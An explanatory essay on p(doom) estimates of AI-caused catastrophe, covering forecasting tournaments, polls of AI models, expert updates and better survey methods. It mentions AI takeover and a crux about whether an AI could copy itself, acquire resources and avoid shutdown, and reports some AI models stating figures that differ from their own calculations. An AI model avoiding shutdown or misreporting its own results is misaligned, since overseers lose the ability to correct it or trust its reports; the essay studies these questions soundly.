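For 2050, the four models' forecasts ranged from 1.5 percent for Anthropic's Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Forecasting Research Institute has some reason to take them seriously, since an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's general forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But that record, like the superforecasters' own, comes from questions that resolve soon. The models also search the web and can find the LEAP results and Hinton's interviews, so their forecasts aren't an independent check on human opinion.

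The software company Opper asked AI models a much looser question and got looser answers. Its poll asked for the probability of "catastrophic/existential/suffering risks" from advanced AI, with no deadline or definition. Opper summarized the results as 10 to 20 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 both gave that range, Grok 4 gave 10 percent, and an open model from OpenAI gave 5 percent. The prompt told the models not to parrot anyone else's estimate, but two of the answers cited AI Impacts' survey. Grok 4's answer gave the survey's median as 10 percent, which was true of only one of the survey's questions. The model had evidently picked up the famous version of the result from its training data or a search.

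In another version, Opper told the models to build a mathematical model of the risk from scratch, without using anyone else's p(doom) as an input. The median rose to 21 percent, and individual answers ranged from 1 to 64 percent. The highest answer came from DeepSeek V3.2, which had previously given 10 to 20 percent. We would expect this spread if other people's estimates had kept the earlier answers close together.

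Even then, some of the answers didn't match their own arithmetic. Grok 4 calculated 7.8 percent but raised its answer to 12 with a vague allowance for unforeseen events. A model called Trinity calculated 10.6 percent and reported 7. People do much the same when they adjust a calculation until it looks sensible.

These polls are suggestive at best. The two prompts differed in several ways, Opper's list of models mixed old and new ones, and nobody repeated the questions to see how much the answers vary by chance. The contrast with AIRO is also smaller than it looks, because AIRO's forecast for 2100, 12.3 percent, is within the range the chatbots gave, and its lower figures are for earlier dates. It would be fairer to ask the same models both questions on the same day, with and without web access.

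## Do estimates move when arguments and evidence change?

The four explanations can look alike in a single survey, but each implies a different pattern over time. If people herd, their estimates should converge once they have met and seen one another's numbers. If estimates are sincere, they should respond to new arguments and evidence, especially surprises. If people give a number mainly to sound worried but sensible, they should keep giving it as the evidence changes, until their audience comes to expect a different one. If the wording of the question produces the number, estimates should stay much the same until the wording changes.

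These predictions overlap, because sincere people may also move their estimates toward those of colleagues they respect, and can keep the same estimate if nothing surprising happens. The most informative cases are therefore those where people argue at length without converging, or don't change their estimates after surprising news.

### Four months of argument

The XPT offered good conditions for herding. From June to October 2022, its 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts, worked through four stages, which Ezra Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. They first made their forecasts in private. They then revised them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. Next, the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could change its own one last time.

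Every participant had to estimate the risks of extinction and catastrophe and answer a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions. They explained their reasoning at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. The recruitment notice offered between $2,000 and $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash prizes. Participants could also earn money by predicting other people's answers to the distant questions. Hadshar gives the final medians for AI.

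| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI reduces humanity to under 5,000 people | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts weren't more alarmed about every risk. Both groups put the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004 percent, a risk forecasters can estimate partly from the historical record. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore be about how fragile the world is.

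Between the first stage and the last, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' odds were still 8 times the superforecasters', down from almost 13 times. Karger put little weight on even this convergence because the experts may have been reacting to the news, and because the test that made the change look statistically significant treated the forecasts as independent, although the forecasters had been talking to one another for months.

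The superforecasters moved slightly away from the experts, and the experts ended further from the range of 10 to 20 percent than they began, so the two groups did not meet in the middle. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views. They think this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions where they could not soon be proved wrong. In line with this, the people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years.

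A more charitable reading of that last pattern is that someone who expects AI to improve exponentially should expect progress to look nearly flat at first, and so should agree with a sceptic about the next two years while disagreeing about the next eighty. Karger raised this possibility when explaining why the two camps' short-range forecasts were so similar.

### A spread of eleven orders of magnitude

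Forecasters within each group disagreed much more than the medians suggest. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum plotted the XPT's raw data on a logarithmic scale. Among the 88 superforecasters who estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Most of the 29 AI experts' answers were spread fairly evenly between one in a thousand and near certainty, but two were far lower. For extinction by 2030, the experts' answers covered about ten orders of magnitude.

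After four months of reading one another's numbers, the tournament's participants had not converged on a common figure. The group that agreed most was the 15 specialists in general existential risk, whose answers for 2100 differed by only one or two orders of magnitude. They belong to a small field with a shared literature, so they may have influenced one another before the tournament began, or they may just share the assumptions that led them into the field.

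The documents that accompanied the AI question mentioned Toby Ord's estimate of 10 percent and a similar one from Joe Carlsmith. One participant suspected that many people had treated these as the doomer's position and hadn't wanted to look even crazier by going higher. If so, a famous middle estimate can act as a ceiling for worried people as well as a target for sceptics. However, several experts went well above 10 percent, and the median expert was well below it.

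People who were good at predicting the others' answers gave lower estimates. Among the fifth of superforecasters who did this best, the median estimate for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. Among the top fifth of AI experts it was 0.24 percent, compared with 3 percent for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people.

Herding could explain this pattern if these five knew what the crowd thought and had joined it, but the pattern could also arise without anyone changing their estimate. People tend to assume that others think as they do, and Karger and his co-authors found that the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. Where most people give low numbers, someone who makes this assumption will guess the median well if their own number is low and badly if it is high.

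Some participants gave more mundane explanations for why so few people changed their minds. They debated in comment threads under anonymous usernames, and replies could take more than a week. One participant, who had spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast about pandemics, had forgotten the arguments by the time replies came. Others blamed team loyalty or wished they could have talked by video. In addition, 51 percent of the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out, so those who finished may have been unusually patient or attached to their opinions.

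### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and members of the wider effective altruism community suggested the worried experts. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, wrote to one another and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried expert spent 31.

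At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10 percent chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 25 percent. By the end, the medians were 0.12 and 20 percent. Many participants who changed their estimates said the arguments in the project weren't the reason. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why the gap remained. The slow comment threads that drew complaints can't explain much of it either.

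The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant by about 1.2 points. Evidence that would move one side often mattered little to the other. Sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated, or lethal technologies developed, while the worried group was mainly uncertain about alignment research.

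The groups agreed on much else. Both gave about a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance, and the worried group 40 percent, to a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, including a collapse in population or in human well-being. But the median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

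For both groups, a highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk, which supports the idea that people are influenced by others. People who follow their peers will cluster with those peers rather than with opponents they met through a research project. Sceptics and worriers did not converge, which is evidence against herding across the whole debate, but each camp could still have formed partly by herding. Herding within a camp would explain how a group of prominent, worried people could share a middle estimate that superforecasters find absurd.

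One reader of the study suggested that the worried group relied on long theoretical arguments because anyone predicting a break with history has to. Another thought this was probably right but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for using them. The second reader took the superforecasters' resistance as strong evidence against the case for doom, because they had little to lose by admitting that the risk was 2 or 3 percent, while the worried experts stood to lose a sense of importance and purpose.

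### Evidence arrives

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares XPT forecasts with outcomes for the 38 of 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters were no more accurate than two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

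Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group had given to the actual outcomes on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
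| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by a factor of about 65, but faster progress in general could have produced all four, so the fair factor is much smaller. Both groups also expected too much from green technology, and the experts overestimated it by more, so the superforecasters weren't too cautious in general. In 2024, machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

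Since then, AI has continued to progress faster than most forecasts predicted. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, compares predictions from several groups with 18 months of results. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts also underestimated it, and that AI company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies were at $100 billion by July. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved maths problem like those with million-dollar Millennium Prizes. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

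Todd's review is less systematic than the XPT's, because he chose which forecasts to discuss, and many of them were his own. He joined the LEAP panel in 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94 percent by September. He also gave a 7 percent chance that AI would solve a major open problem by the end of 2027. But he and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

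His explanation for the errors shows how a sincere middle estimate can go wrong. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether a recent acceleration would last or progress would return to its older pace, so he often forecast something about halfway between. That was a sensible way to limit his error, but only one of the two trends could continue, and the halfway forecast matched neither. Someone who reaches an estimate of 12 percent by averaging a theory on which AI is safe with one on which it is dangerous should likewise treat that estimate as provisional, and move it away from the middle as evidence for either theory comes in.

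People do change their forecasts in response to this kind of evidence. In the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the LEAP panel forecast how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where electricity ranks at 8 and farming at 9. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three quarters of individual forecasts stayed within a point of their earlier value, but the gap between the two groups halved after nine months of news, though no one had asked them to persuade each other.

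### Fast AI and dangerous AI are separate forecasts

Among XPT participants, accuracy on the 38 resolved questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The data therefore don't support the inference that superforecasters who underestimated AI progress must also be underestimating the risk of AI catastrophe. This is weak evidence, since only some of the resolved questions were about AI, and skill at two-year forecasts may not carry over to eighty-year ones. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use track records to settle who is right about the risk of catastrophe.

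Asking forecasters to assume progress is a better way to measure how much it matters. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants for the chance of human extinction by 2100 if artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that could fully replace human labour) arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports the answers alongside the same people's original estimates of extinction from AI.

| Group | Original estimate | If such AI arrives by 2070 |
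|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.225% | 1% |
| AI experts | 2% | 6% |

The assumption made the superforecasters' median more than four times as high, so their doubts about progress had been lowering it. But even under the assumption, their median was still below the experts' original figure. Most of the disagreement must therefore be about what happens after powerful AI exists, such as whether it would pursue goals nobody intended, how hard it would be to kill every human, and how well society would respond, and four benchmark scores provide little evidence on these questions.

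Faster progress should have raised the superforecasters' estimates somewhat, but there is little sign that it has. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050 was 0.73 percent in the 2022 XPT and 0.88 percent in the 2026 LEAP survey. The experts' median fell from 5 percent to 2 percent. The two panels contained different people, and more than 40 percent of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, so the experts' apparent fall may only reflect who took part. The similarity of the superforecasters' figures is harder to explain that way. They may have seen reassuring evidence about safety that offset the faster progress, or they may give a very low number out of habit, as other people might give 10 percent.

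### Whose numbers have moved?

Several well-known people have given estimates more than once.

| Person | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% (June 2024) | 10–20% (October 2026) |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% (2023) | 25% (September 2025) |
| Joe Carlsmith | about 5% (2021) | over 10% (May 2022) |
| Dan Hendrycks | about 20% | over 80% (December 2023) |
| Paul Christiano | 22% for an AI takeover (2023) | "meaningful risk" of losing control (September 2026) |

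Hendrycks made the largest move, from 20 to 80 percent. This multiplied the odds by 16 and took his estimate from the top of the middle range to well outside it. Someone who had chosen 20 percent because it was comfortable to say would have had little reason to change it. But a high estimate probably also sounded less eccentric after May 2023, when Hendrycks's own organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence warning about extinction that hundreds of scientists and executives signed.

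Amodei moved from a range to its upper end, which may mean that he had become more worried, or only that his interviewer wanted one number.

Christiano no longer seems to be answering the same question. The warning that Chivers reported in September 2026 gave no number, and what was new was the timing, with Christiano seeing the danger coming "in the very near term". A person can come to expect the danger decades sooner without changing their overall p(doom). That change matters greatly for what anyone should do, but a list of single percentages would not show it.

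Hinton's estimate has changed least, apart from the 1 percent that El País attributed to him. He has said 10 to 20 percent for more than two years, during which AI went from struggling with competition mathematics to solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. He kept to that range in his BBC interview of December 2024, though he also said that progress had been much faster than he expected. His public figure is partly an average of other people's opinions, so it may have stayed the same because theirs did. Or it may have become his way of saying that the danger is serious, as his remark about the car that might roll over suggests.

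### Worry now, if you expect to worry later

In his 2023 essay *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith argues that people should already be as worried about AI as they expect to be once they can see very advanced systems up close. Many people, including Carlsmith by his own account, find the danger abstract until a new system makes it vivid, then raise their estimates even though they had expected a system of that kind.

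His rule follows from the mathematics of probability. A consistent person's estimate today must equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a researcher puts the risk at 5 percent, thinks there is an even chance of human-level AI by 2035, and expects to raise the estimate to 30 percent if it comes. The researcher's estimate should already be at least 15 percent, the average of 30 and zero, even if it would fall to zero should human-level AI not arrive by then. The rule also limits the chance a person can assign to a large rise in their estimate. Someone who says 2 percent can't consistently believe they have more than a 4 percent chance of one day saying 50 percent.

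The superforecasters' answers may conflict with this rule. They gave 1 percent for extinction if artificial general intelligence arrived by 2070. Anyone who held that view and thought such AI was at least 50 percent likely by then should have given at least 0.5 percent overall, but their median was 0.225 percent. In the main tournament, which used a different definition, their median date for an "advanced AI system" was 2060. These figures don't show that any one superforecaster was inconsistent, because medians can come from different people, and the second definition may have been easier to meet. But by Carlsmith's argument, people should look for this kind of gap in their own estimates.

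The rule doesn't require estimates to keep rising. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought there was about a 1 percent chance that evaluators would find an AI able to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. If that happened, they would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1 percent to about 1 percent. If it didn't, they should lower it to about 0.09 percent to be consistent. So a sincere sceptic should expect, with about 99 percent probability, to lower their estimate only slightly.

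How much a calibrated forecaster's estimate should move depends on how much uncertainty new evidence removes. A forecaster who gives a probability of p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.1275 at 15 percent. New evidence should lower that expected score, and the expected squared change in the estimate equals the expected drop in the score. If the evidence lowers the expected score by 5 percent, the expected squared change is 0.05 × 0.1275, or about 0.0064, and a typical change is the square root of that, around 8 percentage points. If it lowers the expected score by only 1 percent, a typical change is less than 4 points, and someone who started at 15 percent would probably still be between 10 and 20.

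A constant p(doom) is reasonable for someone who thinks the last few years have revealed very little about whether AI will end in catastrophe. It is also reasonable for someone who expected progress this fast, or who was surprised by it but equally surprised by how well safety methods worked. It is harder to justify for someone who admits being surprised, believes that speed makes AI more dangerous, and can name no good news to offset this. Suppose such a person had given rapid progress a 30 percent chance, with a 30 percent risk of doom if it came and 5 percent if it didn't. Their overall estimate was 12.5 percent. If they now think rapid progress is 80 percent likely, it should be 25 percent.

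Hinton could fall into either group. He has said that progress surprised him, but he hasn't said how much his estimate depends on the speed of progress or whether anything has reassured him in the meantime.

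## How could such estimates be collected and stated better?

Listeners would learn more from Hinton's range if he said what it depended on. Some critics doubt that any explanation could make such numbers useful, and think people should stop giving them, at least to governments.

### The case against giving a number

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make that case in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They say a forecaster can convince a sceptic in only three ways. The first is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. The second is to calculate from a theory. Scientists can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation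 will develop. The third is personal judgement, which varies widely. After months of debate in the XPT, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 still ran from 0.25 to 12 percent.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record can't make up for a missing explanation here, as it sometimes can elsewhere, because exaggerating tiny risks barely worsens a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true chance of every event and gives it, and another who also knows it but never says less than 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, with true chances spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, the first would reliably get a better Brier score only after about a trillion questions.

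A test of forecasters' track records could use only rare events. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each of 300 unrelated dangers and none of them happens. That is evidence that the figures were too high, because accurate figures would produce this result only about 1 time in 20. But a forecaster who passed this test on floods and bank failures might still be wrong about superintelligence.

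Narayanan and Kapoor don't mind if researchers or companies use these forecasts, but they object to governments restricting people's freedom, for example by banning the open release of AI models, based on a number that nobody can justify. The journalist Amanda Shendruk is blunter, calling p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign" in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026).

### Decisions imply a probability anyway

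The best reply is that governments have to choose some policy, and any policy makes sense only if the risk is within some range. Suppose a safety rule would cost $50 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that the government counts as a $10 trillion loss. The rule is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 1 percent, since half of 1 percent of $10 trillion is $50 billion. A government that accepts these figures and rejects the rule is acting as though the risk is below 1 percent, even if its ministers refuse to discuss probabilities.

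Hickman (2024), then working at the forecasting platform Metaculus, uses this argument against Narayanan and Kapoor in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. They recommend policies that suit a range of possible risk estimates, and Hickman asks what range. They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and Hickman asks by how much. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers added that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be sure that restrictions are unnecessary.

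Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also deliberately covers only one side. It lists reasons why estimates might be too high, such as people using a high p(doom) to show commitment to the cause, but not reasons why they might be too low. They think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others. That is a defensible rule for deciding when a state may act, but it doesn't help estimate how large the danger is.

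Still, the reply supports rough estimates better than precise ones. The government in the example only has to judge whether the risk is above 1 percent, so it doesn't matter whether the figure is 12 or 18 percent. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that even a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, technology that humanity might not survive would justify urgent research and precautions. Cosmos Institute points out that institutions often manage without a headline figure by funding several approaches at once, starting with cheap measures they can reverse, and waiting for visible progress before spending more. Such plans still imply some probability, since no government funds several approaches to an alien invasion, but they depend less on getting it right.

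### What a shared number hides

Eliezer Yudkowsky also dislikes p(doom), though lists of estimates nearly always include his. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, he says the probability should depend on what people do about the danger, and that people who give the same number may expect completely different outcomes. He also says that most people lack the training to express such a number meaningfully, and that turning a rough intuition into a number may distort it.

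Two people can have the same p(doom) but disagree about the probabilities behind it. Suppose one thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving this century and a 75 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. Another thinks it has a 75 percent chance of arriving and a 20 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. Both have a p(doom) of 15 percent. If superintelligence arrived tomorrow, the first person's p(doom) would rise to 75 percent and the second's to only 20 percent.

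Harford tells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast could have been perfectly accurate and still useless, because they hadn't considered whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles. He doubts that the "ritual exchange" of p(doom)s is a good way to start serious conversations about regulating AI or preventing a catastrophe.

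Yudkowsky would rather ask people for the minimum policy they think would prevent extinction. Readers on LessWrong found this hard to answer too. One asked whose policy he meant, and another asked whether it had to cut the chance of extinction to 10 percent, 1 percent or zero. His question may reveal more about how someone thinks, but it needs a probability to be precise.

Neel Nanda, who gave an estimate of at least 10 percent in 2026, has also declined to give a number. He told an interviewer that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that asking for off-the-cuff figures makes them seem more important than they are.

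Defenders of numerical estimates answer that refusing to give numbers hides disagreement even more than giving them does. Hickman illustrates how differently people read the same words with an exercise that asked 23 NATO officers what probability they attached to phrases such as "very unlikely". In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, Scott Alexander notes that "very unlikely" describes both the chance that people will reach Pluto by 2050 and the chance that they will reach the Andromeda galaxy. The host of a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy writer Dean Ball thought it became much clearer once Tegmark had said over 90 percent and Ball under 0.1 percent. To him, those numbers seemed to explain most of their disagreement about policy.

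Numerical estimates also let people catch mistakes, including one in an invented example of Hickman's. A sceptic gives AI catastrophe a one in a million chance, thinks a huge AI-enabled cyberattack is 1 percent likely, and would raise the estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. By Carlsmith's rule about expected changes of mind, the sceptic should already say at least one in 100,000, ten times the stated figure. Nobody could have noticed this if the example had used "extremely unlikely" and "very unlikely" instead of numbers.

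Asking for someone's p(doom) is therefore worthwhile if you also ask for the reasoning behind it. Harford's complaint is fair when the number appears without that reasoning, as it usually does in lists and headlines.

### Private answers, and where they came from

The simplest remedy for herding is to collect everyone's answer before they talk to one another, as the XPT did. This prevents people from copying others in the room, but not from copying numbers they already know. AI as Normal Technology warns that the XPT's published medians could become the starting point for later forecasters, especially if reciprocal scoring rewards them for predicting one another's answers. Organisers could ask which public estimates each person remembers, such as Hinton's range, and check whether those who remember a given estimate answer differently.

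To stop people from choosing a number that makes them look good, a survey also has to hide who gave each answer from its organisers. Someone may adjust an answer even if only an employer or a funder will see it. Anonymous surveys avoid this, but they make it harder to connect an estimate with the forecasting record of the person who gave it.

A second remedy is to ask for two numbers, the independent impression and the all-things-considered estimate. Robins published both, 42.22 and 17.42 percent, so a reader who trusted superforecasters less than he did could recalculate the combined estimate with less weight on them. Someone collecting opinions could use only the independent impressions, to avoid counting the superforecasters again with every person who defers to them.

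Anyone combining these independent impressions also needs to know how much evidence they share. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) combines two experts' estimates of 15 and 20 percent. The result is about 17 percent if the experts have read the same articles, but about 4 percent if their evidence is entirely separate and both started from 50 percent. If both had instead started from 10 percent, the same arithmetic would give 28 percent. People who publish an independent impression should therefore say roughly where they started and what changed their minds.

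### Ranges, conditions and odds

A range avoids false precision, but listeners need to know what it means. "Between 5 and 50 percent" might reflect several definitions of doom, several theories of AI, or a reluctance to choose. Alexander argues that a probability doesn't need to show how much its author knows. A person should give 50 percent for heads whether a coin is fair or biased in an unknown direction, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports the answer can ask.

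Lohn says policymakers should always ask how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it won't. Lohn imagines a six-sided die on which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from one in six to four in six, depending on the hidden faces, though the visible faces alone suggest one in three. Lohn calls the lower bound Belief and the upper bound Plausibility, terms from a branch of mathematics for reasoning about ignorance.

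Applied to AI, this method distinguishes between people who give the same probability but have different amounts of evidence. One expert at 25 percent might have a lot of evidence on both sides, while another has hardly any on either. The method has serious weaknesses, which Lohn acknowledges. Experts have less practice judging these quantities than judging probabilities, and different rules for combining their answers can give very different results. An easier way to give a range is to say where one's estimate would probably be after another year of study. The range shows how settled the estimate is, and the speaker can check it a year later.

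Conditional estimates address Yudkowsky's complaint that p(doom) ignores what people do. LEAP's experts, for example, gave very different figures depending on whether AI progress was slow or rapid. Estimates can also be conditional on policy. A researcher might say 15 percent because they expect governments to act, and would say 25 percent otherwise. A minister who hears only "15 percent" could decide that the danger is small enough to do nothing, which would make the estimate too low.

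The wording of a conditional question also affects the answers. People asked what would happen "if countries sign a treaty" may imagine that disasters had frightened countries into signing, and a world with such disasters may be unusually dangerous. To isolate the treaty's effect, the question should ask what would happen if countries signed one next year with everything else as it is now. Conditional answers are also easy to misquote. On LessWrong, one critic of asking about superintelligence "under present conditions" predicted that people would keep mistaking the answers for forecasts of what will happen.

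Asking for odds as well as percentages guards against the format effect that Karger found, in which the public's estimates fell sharply after people saw a list of rare events with their odds. The size of that effect surprised an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute, who was speaking personally, but the employee thought it would be smaller among experts, who already had opinions, and superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A survey could test this by asking half its participants for percentages first and the other half for odds first. Someone who says 2 percent and then one in a million hasn't settled on an estimate, and should be asked to reconcile the two. Using both formats removes a distortion of the percentage scale but can't show which answer is right.

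### Smaller harms that someone can check

Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's progress and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. Harford sees similar value in AIRO, whose AI forecasters also estimate the chance of much smaller disasters, starting at a loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People can observe whether these disasters happen, and might learn something from them about larger risks.

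Forecasts of smaller AI disasters are hard to turn into an estimate of catastrophe. Cosmos Institute contrasts AI with Covid, where scientists could put hospital admissions into a model and compare its predictions with actual deaths. No tested model connects a cyberattack with the end of humanity. Forecasters can still say in advance how much such an attack would change their p(doom), as participants did in the adversarial collaboration reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. This makes it harder to explain away bad news later, though two people can agree on every small forecast and still disagree about p(doom).

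### Paying people for unpopular honesty

None of these methods gives people a reason to be honest if they expect to suffer for it. *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposed a way to reward honest answers that nobody can check. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer it. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In an example from *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards* (2013), 50 percent of people give an answer that they collectively expected from 25 percent. That answer is "surprisingly common", and its score is the natural logarithm of 50/25, or 0.69. People lose points separately for poor predictions.

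The method relies on people treating their own opinion as evidence about what others think. Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether they put the risk above 50 percent, and they all know that the share of such pessimists is either 40 percent or 10 percent. They start out thinking these equally likely. By Bayes' rule, a pessimist should give the higher share an 80 percent chance, and any other researcher should give it 40 percent. Pessimists will therefore predict that 34 percent of the field will say yes, and the others will predict 22 percent. If everyone else is honest, the answers earn the scores below.

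| Answer | If 40% are pessimists | If 10% are pessimists |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, above 50% | +0.42 | −0.83 |
| No | −0.20 | +0.16 |

A pessimist expects to score 0.8 × 0.42 − 0.2 × 0.83, or about +0.17, by saying yes, and −0.12 by saying no. Everyone else expects to score −0.33 by saying yes and +0.02 by saying no. Pessimists therefore do best by answering honestly, even though they know they are in the minority. Reciprocal scoring would instead reward them for moving toward the median they expect.

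The Bayesian truth serum has worked on simpler questions. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes surveys that asked people whether they recognised brand names and scientific terms, a third of which were invented. The scoring heavily penalised people who claimed to recognise the invented ones, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful.

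The serum is harder to apply to p(doom). Lehmann notes that it works only for questions with fixed categories, so a survey would have to ask whether an estimate falls below 1 percent, between 1 and 10, and so on. People could also earn at least as much by coordinating on dishonest answers. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) explains that Prelec found the reward for honesty shrinks toward zero when people already know how common each answer is, or when they give the same answer for different reasons. Both are true of p(doom) to some extent, since surveys have published the spread of estimates and people reach 15 percent in many ways. A small payment is also unlikely to outweigh a fear of losing one's job, so the serum would work best in an anonymous survey. Even then, it rewards people for reporting what they believe, and those beliefs may be badly mistaken.

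### Reworking "my p(doom) is about 15 percent"

A researcher who says "my p(doom) is about 15 percent" could mean almost any of the things described above. Here is an invented version that someone else could compare with their own:

> I think there's about a 15 percent chance, or roughly 1 in 7, that by the end of 2100 AI wipes out humanity or permanently takes control away from it. I put extinction alone at about 6 percent. My own reasoning gives 30 percent for the two together, but I lowered my estimate because colleagues I respect say about 7 percent. Another year of study would probably leave me between 8 and 25 percent. I'd say 5 percent if the leading countries enforced limits on the most powerful AI from 2028, and 25 percent if they didn't. I think they're equally likely to do so or not. I also think there's a 20 percent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI-driven accident or attack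 kills at least 1,000 people. If that happened, I'd raise my 2100 estimate to 19 percent. Otherwise, I'd lower it to 14.

The figures are consistent with one another. The average of 5 and 25 is 15, and so is the average of 19 and 14 when weighted by the chance of the smaller disaster. The log-odds average of 30 and 7 percent is also about 15.

Suppose a colleague gives 15 percent for the same event and deadline, but would say 14 percent with the limits and 16 without them. The colleague and the researcher have the same p(doom) but disagree about whether the limits are worth having. Evan Hubinger's figure of over 10 percent is for extinction within a decade, while the researcher gives extinction only 6 percent by 2100. Hubinger is therefore more worried than the researcher, though his figure might look lower on a list next to the researcher's 15.

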